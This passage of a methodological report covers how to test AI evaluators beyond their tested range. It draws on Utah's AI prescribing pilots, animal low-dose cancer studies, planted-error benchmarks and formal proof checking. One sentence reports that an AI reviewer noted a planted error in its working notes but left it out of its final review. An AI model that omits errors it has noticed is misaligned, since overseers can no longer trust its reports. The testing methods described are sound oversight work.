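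The low share of correct submissions does most of the damage. At 5%, the grader could work alone only if it accepted fewer than 0.5% of wrong proofs, and it accepts 2% even at level 1. A stronger writer would change this. If p is the share of submitted proofs that are correct and F is the false acceptance rate, the 10% target requires

p / (1 − p) ≥ 9F / 0.8

The writer would have to get at least 49% of its proofs right under the linear curve, 63% under the quadratic and 82% under the exponential. The developer could require 82% for unsupervised use, and lower that threshold if tests rule out the steeper curves. The developer would also have to remeasure F for the stronger writer.

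### Utah's prescribing pilot

A pilot in Utah shows how a regulator can withdraw human checks in stages. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began using AI to prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. This AI prescribes rather than grades, but the state also had to decide how much checking to require and for how long. The table lists the stages described in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) and what the state can conclude from the rule of three if physicians find no serious problems.

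| Stage | What physicians check | Upper bound on the rate of serious problems |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Every prescription, before the patient receives it | 3% |
| Up to 500 patients | Every case afterwards, at least weekly | 0.6% |
| Later patients | A 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect | 3% for a month with 1,000 patients |

To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, and the state's written approval. In the first stage, two physicians must approve each prescription, so a lack of adverse events is evidence about the physicians' review as well as the AI. The agreement rate is better evidence about the AI alone, but 100 cases are too few to measure it precisely. If physicians would disagree with the AI 7% of the time, it would still have a 29% chance of meeting the 95% target.

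The second stage gives the strongest evidence, because the AI acts alone and physicians still review every case. However, a patient may use the wrong treatment for a week before anyone notices. In the third stage, pooling the monthly samples gives a tighter bound, but only while the AI and the mix of patients stay the same. After a major update, the count should start again.

Zaid Fadul, the company's chief medical adviser, told KSL that the company had also tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). If none of those cases had a serious mistake, the upper bound on the rate of serious mistakes would be 0.03%, but it would cover only mistakes that a reviewer could spot without seeing how patients responded to treatment.

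An earlier Utah pilot checks more cases. It lets another company's AI renew prescriptions for conditions such as diabetes and depression. Physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The corresponding bounds are 1.2% and 0.3%. The stricter checks make sense because mistakes with these drugs can do more harm than mistakes with an acne cream, even though a doctor has already prescribed the drugs once.

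The acne pilot also limits the AI to treating adults with mild to moderate acne, and clinicians handle any case that needs more than a topical treatment. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the permission to 12 months and to the services in the company's proposal, which the parties can amend only in writing. The company may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical harm caused by the AI's outputs, so it bears some of the cost if its estimates are too optimistic.

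Fadul hopes to extend the service to patients aged 13 and over, and sees promise in using AI for urinary tract infections and influenza. The pilot will not have tested the AI on any of these patients, so its record on adults with acne would set no bound for them under the rule of three. Each new group would need its own first 100 cases.

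## Testing the extrapolation against later data

Anyone who uses an evaluator beyond its tested range is relying on a forecast and should eventually check it against data. Toxicologists have seldom done this for low doses because it takes thousands of animals. Idahosa-Taylor (2012), in *Critical Evaluation of Evidence Concerning the Empirical Form of Dose-Response Relationships*, found only three experiments, one each on mice, rats and trout, that were large enough to measure tumour rates well below the usual 10%.

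### The ED01 mouse study

The mouse experiment is the National Center for Toxicological Research's 2-AAF study, mentioned earlier. It is called ED01, short for the effective dose for an extra 1% of tumours. The 24,192 mice ate feed containing up to 150 parts per million (ppm) of the chemical. Liver tumours rose nearly in proportion to the dose, but bladder tumours stayed rare up to about 60 ppm and then increased steeply.

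The center's scientists thought the liver results supported a no-threshold curve and the bladder results didn't contradict it. A Society of Toxicology task force reanalysed the data, taking account of when each tumour appeared, and concluded that doses below 60 ppm had no effect on the bladder. Kodell, Gaylor and colleagues replied for the center in *Response to the society of toxicology task force re-examination of the ED01* (1983) that the task force's model predicted too many bladder tumours in untreated mice, which made low doses look protective. Gaylor and others later had one pathologist re-examine the bladder tumours. They found no trend between 0 and 60 ppm and called the shape of the curve in that range uncertain.

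Part of the dispute was about how to draw the graph. Suppose the tumour rate is proportional to dose, and a dose of 100 gives tumours to 10% of animals. Doses of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 then give rates of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. A logarithmic dose axis spaces these four doses evenly, so the curve looks flat at first and then rises steeply, as if there were a threshold. If the tumour rate is also on a logarithmic axis, the line is straight. Purchase and Auton plotted the bladder data both ways in 1995, and the threshold was obvious on the first graph and much less evident on the second. They also calculated that detecting an effect as small as the one seen at the lowest dose would have taken 27,000 mice in that group alone, more than the whole study used.

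The National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) describes an explanation that fits both organs. At high doses, 2-AAF damages DNA in the bladder and also makes bladder cells multiply, and the two effects reinforce each other. At lower doses only the DNA damage remains, so the bladder curve may also be straight there, but much shallower than at high doses. The chemical doesn't make cells multiply in every organ, and the liver curve appears straight throughout. A toxicologist who had checked the straight line only against these animals' liver data would have trusted it too much for their bladders.

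### The rat study and the effect of background tumours

In *Dose and time relationships for tumor induction in the liver and esophagus*, Peto, Gray and colleagues analysed 4,080 rats that drank water containing one of two nitrosamines for life, at 16 doses. Below 1 ppm, liver tumours were proportional to dose. The chemical caused them in about 25% of rats at 1 ppm and about 2.5% at 0.1 ppm. Only one of the nitrosamines caused tumours of the oesophagus, and these rose with roughly the cube of the dose, so halving the dose cut them to about an eighth.

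Untreated rats sometimes developed liver tumours but never oesophageal ones. For males given N-nitrosodiethylamine, the researchers' formulas for how fast tumours appear contain these terms, where d is the daily dose in milligrams per kilogram:

oesophagus: 21d³

liver: 19(d + 0.04)⁴

The 0.04 acts like a dose the rats are already receiving, as in Crump and colleagues' argument about background cancers. With the background subtracted, cutting d from 0.4 to 0.04 reduces the liver term almost a thousandfold. Cutting it from 0.004 to 0.0004 reduces the term only about elevenfold, close to the tenfold reduction a straight line would give.

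The formula makes the low-dose evidence look stronger than it is. To get enough tumours, the researchers pooled data from both sexes and both chemicals, and even then the trend across the four lowest doses was barely significant. Peto and colleagues warned against trusting their formulas outside the range of doses used to fit them.

### Forty thousand trout

Bailey, Reddy and colleagues (2009), in *Nonlinear cancer response at ultralow dose*, tested even lower doses by using trout. Oregon State University, where they worked, said trout experiments cost about 5% as much as rodent ones. The local trout also had a low background rate of liver cancer, historically about one case per 1,000 fish. The researchers fed 40,800 trout diets containing 0 to 225 ppm of dibenzo[a,l]pyrene, a carcinogen found in smoke, for four weeks. They then returned the fish to a normal diet for nine months before examining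 them for tumours.

At the lowest dose, the fish had about two extra liver tumours per 10,000. The researchers tried nine curves, and three fitted the liver data well. All three predicted fewer tumours than EPA's default line, and the gap grew as the dose decreased. The table gives the dose, in parts per billion of feed, at which each curve predicts one extra cancer per million fish.

| Curve | Liver | Multiple of default | Stomach | Multiple of default |
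|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA's default line | 0.126 | 1 | 0.326 | 1 |
| Ryzin-Rai | 66 | 520 | 460 | 1,400 |
| Logit | 158 | 1,250 | 120 | 370 |
| Probit | 186 | 1,480 | 1,813 | 5,600 |

For the liver, the default line therefore puts this dose 500 to 1,500 times too low, if the fitted curves are right. But nobody observed a risk of one in a million, so most of this gap is itself an extrapolation. The line's starting point was 100,000 times 0.126 parts per billion, or 12.6 ppm. At the lowest tested dose, 0.45 ppm, it predicts

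0.1 × 0.45 / 12.6 ≈ 36 extra tumours per 10,000

The default line predicted about 36 extra tumours per 10,000 fish, but the fish had about two, a gap of about 18-fold. Two extra tumours are hard to distinguish from none when the background is about ten, but 36 would have been obvious. The study is therefore strong evidence that the default line was too high for these fish, but weak evidence about how much too high it becomes at lower doses.

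A simple approximation shows how sensitive the larger figure is. If risk below the 10% dose falls with the power s of the dose, the gap at one in a million is

gap = 100,000^(1 − 1/s)

The Ryzin-Rai curve had s = 2.28, which gives a gap of about 640. The 95% confidence interval for s ran from about 1.6 to 3.0, which gives gaps of roughly 70 to 2,100. The published range of 500 to 1,500 reflects only the choice among three curves.

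Critics can also object that trout aren't mammals and that four weeks of exposure is a poor test of a line that regulators use for lifetime exposure. Bailey and colleagues limited their conclusions to this species, chemical and protocol. They had hoped DNA damage would predict tumours, but the damage fell much more slowly than the tumours did as the dose decreased.

### A second chemical and a result in the other direction

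The same laboratory then repeated the experiment with aflatoxin B1, a poison made by mould. *Cancer Risk at Ultra-low Dose*, by Bailey, Williams and colleagues, gives a preliminary estimate of the power as 1.42 after excluding fish with a fatty liver disease and 1.31 with all fish included. The default line was too cautious by a factor of only 32 or 17. Both estimates were statistically incompatible with a straight line, but *The rainbow trout liver cancer model* (Williams, 2012) calls the response "relatively linear", and EFSA's *Risk assessment of aflatoxins in food* treats it as linear at low concentrations. At these powers, a tenfold cut in dose reduces tumours 20- to 26-fold, so both descriptions are understandable.

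A straight line can also understate the risk. Stenbäck, Peto and Shubik (1981), in *Initiation and promotion at different ages and doses in 2200 mice*, gave mice a single dose of a carcinogen, followed by a substance that promotes tumour growth. Cutting the carcinogen dose 30-fold reduced the effect only threefold, apparently because even the lowest dose had nearly saturated the skin's response. A straight line drawn from the high doses would have understated the low-dose risk by a factor of ten or more.

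None of these experiments came near a risk of one in a million. The mouse and rat studies gave reliable data down to about 1%, and even the trout study's two in 10,000 is 200 times too high. With a background of one in 1,000, the sample-size formula used earlier for radiation studies gives

n = 7.85 × 2 × 0.001 / 0.000001² ≈ 16 billion

fish in each group.

People who test AI evaluators don't have this problem, because the errors that matter are common enough to count in a few hundred items. What they lack is hard items with known correct verdicts. The animal studies are still another reason to count an evaluator's errors separately for each topic. Its errors on algebra may follow the forecast while its errors on geometry depart from it, just as the results for the bladder differed from those for the liver.

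### Holding out the hardest level

The simplest test uses data the developer can already collect. The developer fits a curve to the results from the easier levels, writes down a prediction for the hardest level, and only then looks at the results for that level. For the proof grader, the developer would fit the three curves to levels 1 to 4 and predict the false acceptance rate at level 5, where the measured rate was 6.2%.

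| Curve fitted to levels 1 to 4 | Prediction for level 5 |
|---|---|
| Line | 4.4% |
| Quadratic | 5.5% |
| Exponential | 6.8% |

The line does worst, but the rates it was fitted to are uncertain. Including that uncertainty, the 95% interval for its prediction runs from 2.5% to 6.3%, so even 1,000 wrong proofs at each level don't quite rule it out. To tell the quadratic from the exponential, the developer would need about 2,700 wrong proofs at level 5, even if the predictions were exact.

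Predicting one level ahead is also easier than predicting three levels ahead, which is what the developer wants to do. A fairer test would draw a line through levels 1 and 2 and use it to predict level 5. That line predicts 2.8%, less than half the measured rate. The developer should therefore be wary of a confident forecast three levels ahead, although this test doesn't show how large the error at level 8 will be.

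Developers can also hold out data from higher levels of training pressure and test their predictions against it, as Gao and colleagues did successfully with their best-of-N formula. But Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result that the accuracy a developer can reach with an imperfect verifier depends on its behaviour at very low false acceptance rates, which measurements with little computing power can't predict. The easy-to-hard training experiments described earlier also held out hard problems, but they mostly measured whether the evaluator helped and didn't test predictions of its error rate.

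The test is misleading if the level wasn't really held out. A developer who tries five curves and reports the one closest to the level 5 result has used level 5 to choose the curve, and needs a new level to test it. The hardest problems may also have been in the grader's training data, since well-known competition problems are widely available with their solutions.

### Planting errors in difficult work

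A tester can also plant a mistake in work that experts believe is correct. This produces wrong answers at levels where experts would need a great deal of time to find natural ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, a November 2026 benchmark, shows how hard this is to do well. It describes 100 errors planted in ten open-access psychology papers, based on a list of 62 types. AI models found nearly all of the first set, so the tester learned almost nothing from it. Making the errors harder to find required deleting passages as well as altering them.

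*ProReviewer* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 115 papers, each with one planted error in a finding, result or conclusion. The paper's own system mentioned the error in 27% of its reviews, compared with 21% for AI-Scientist-v2, which used a much larger model. With 115 papers, each figure is uncertain by about eight percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance. In some of its failures, the paper's system had noted the error in its working notes but left it out of the review. Testers should therefore check the notes too, because a system that notices errors without reporting them needs a different fix from one that misses them.

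These percentages depend heavily on which errors the testers keep. For *FLAWS* (2025), a language model discarded planted errors if it judged that an AI reviewer would find them more than about 20% of the time. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) instead checked that reviewers could detect its planted errors, which included reversed conclusions and numbers that contradicted a table. The same reviewer could have a low detection rate on the first set and a high one on the second. Planted errors are therefore better for comparing two graders, or one grader at two levels, than for estimating how many natural errors a grader will miss.

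The test also needs intact work, because an evaluator that accepts few flawed answers may also reject many correct ones. Gupta and Joshi report that one reward model accepted only 2.0% of artificially corrupted answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. For the proof grader, the developer could take level 8 proofs that two mathematicians have approved, remove a necessary case from some, and mix them with the untouched proofs. If the true false acceptance rate is about 15%, testing 200 altered proofs would measure it to within five percentage points. The altered proofs should come from many different originals, so that they count as independent trials. A mathematician must also confirm that each alteration breaks the argument, because a competent reader can often fill in a deleted step.

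### Waiting for the truth to arrive

For some tasks, nobody knows the right verdict today, but an experiment or a later decision will supply it. The evaluator records its verdict now, and the tester scores it when the result comes in. This design is the closest of these to real use because it can include items that no expert could grade at the time.

*ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) tested six language models as judges against decisions by the maintainers of Mathlib, a large library of formal mathematics. For each of 218 items, a judge scored the version that the maintainers first sent back and the version they eventually accepted. Depending on the model, the judge preferred the accepted version between 63.5% and 80.8% of the time. This measures whether a judge shares the maintainers' taste in proofs, not whether it can detect a false one. Because the maintainers made their decisions before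 the test, the accepted versions may have been in some judges' training data. A strict test would use only decisions made after the judge had given its scores.

Laboratories usually test only the ideas that look promising, which hides half of the evaluator's errors. Suppose a grader accepts 200 of 1,000 predictions about chemical reactions. The laboratory tests 100 accepted predictions and finds 30 wrong. That gives the share of accepted predictions that are wrong, but not the false acceptance rate, because nobody knows how many wrong predictions the grader rejected. If the laboratory also tests 100 rejected predictions and finds five correct, the estimates for the whole batch are:

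| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 140 | 60 |
| Rejected | 40 | 760 |

The false acceptance rate is 60/820, or 7%, and the false rejection rate is 40/180, or 22%. The second figure is rough because it comes from only five predictions.

Questions that an experiment can settle in a week may be easier than those that take two years, so early results can make the grader look more accurate than it is. By the time the slow results arrive, the developer may have replaced the grader, and the score will apply to a system no longer in use. Experiments also fail for reasons unrelated to the prediction, so the laboratory should repeat a sample of them.

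### Machine-checked proofs as reference answers

In mathematics, a formal proof checker can judge proofs that human graders struggle with. A tester gives the AI grader an ordinary written proof and compares its verdict with what the checker has established. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* notes that formal methods have reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but that people and models will grade most proofs in ordinary language until formal tools cover more of research mathematics.

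As in the Yang–Mills case described earlier, the checker certifies only the formal statement it receives, and that statement may not match the problem. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five formal benchmarks that reported 4,833 defects, 398 of them proven mechanically. Some statements were impossible to prove, and others were trivially true. The judge's instructions in *Lean-GAP* (2026), a set of graduate algebra exercises, warn about formal statements whose conclusion is "True". The checker accepts a proof of such a statement even though the proof establishes nothing about algebra.

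Researchers therefore check the translation separately. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) accepts a formal statement only if it compiles and two language-model judges each give it at least 9 out of 10 for matching the original. In *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026), the judges look for changed assumptions, number ranges, quantifiers and definitions, and may answer "uncertain". These checks are sensible, but they make the reference answer depend on the same kind of evaluator being tested, so a mathematician should read at least a sample of the statements.

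Even a perfect translation doesn't show that the written proof is correct, because a true theorem can have a bad proof. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) examines whether formal versions of Euclid's *Elements* follow the steps of the textbook argument, since a formal proof can reach the same conclusion by another route. Translating the written argument step by step helps, but it also introduces errors. *LeanSide* (2026), a system that translates students' proofs into Lean and checks them, marked 11 of 56 fully correct proofs as containing an error and another four as incomplete. A tester who treated its verdicts as correct would wrongly blame a grader for accepting those 15 proofs.

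A machine-checked result is more useful for showing that a written proof is wrong. If the software has proved that a statement is false, every written proof of that statement must contain an error. A tester could alter true theorems slightly, keep the altered versions that the software refutes, and ask a strong model to argue for them. If the grader rejects all 300 out of 300 such arguments, the rule of three puts its false acceptance rate on arguments of this kind below 1%. The rate may be higher on bad proofs of true theorems, since a grader can reject an argument for a false statement by recognising that the statement is false, without finding the faulty step.

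The Yang–Mills proof could supply very hard material for this test because it exists both as a written text and in Lean. A tester could split it into hundreds of intermediate results, alter some, and see which ones Lean refutes. But these results would all come from one argument, so a grader's success on them would be little evidence of how well it would do in number theory.

### What to record before the test

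The ED01 dispute lasted for decades partly because analysts chose their models and axes after seeing the tumours. The study's designers had set out to find the 1% dose, not to test for a threshold. A developer can avoid much of this by giving a reviewer a dated record before the test begins. Suppose the developer has permission to use the proof grader at level 6 as long as its false acceptance rate is below 15%, and plans to test it on 400 wrong proofs. The record might read:

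| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Predicted false acceptance rate | 8.6%, from the quadratic curve, or about 34 acceptances |
| Interval | 16 to 56 acceptances, covering all three curves and chance variation in the test |
| Result that withdraws permission | 48 acceptances or more |

With 47 acceptances or fewer, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 15%. If the quadratic curve is right, the grader will almost certainly pass. If the exponential curve is right, the grader's true rate is 10.9%, which is still tolerable, but the grader has about a one in four chance of failing. A larger test would reduce that chance.

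The developer uses the interval to check the forecast and the withdrawal point to decide whether the grader stays in use. If there are 52 acceptances, the forecast holds, but the grader must be withdrawn because the developer can no longer show that the rate is tolerable. Ten acceptances would allow the grader to stay in use, but the forecast would have failed. The developer should then find out why before predicting level 7, since the proofs may have been easier than labelled or the grader may have seen them before.

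The record should also specify the difficulty scale, the version of the grader, the model that writes the proofs, who settles disputed verdicts, and the maximum number of attempts. A grader with a true rate of 15% has about a 4% chance of passing this test in one attempt, but a 17% chance of passing at least once in five.
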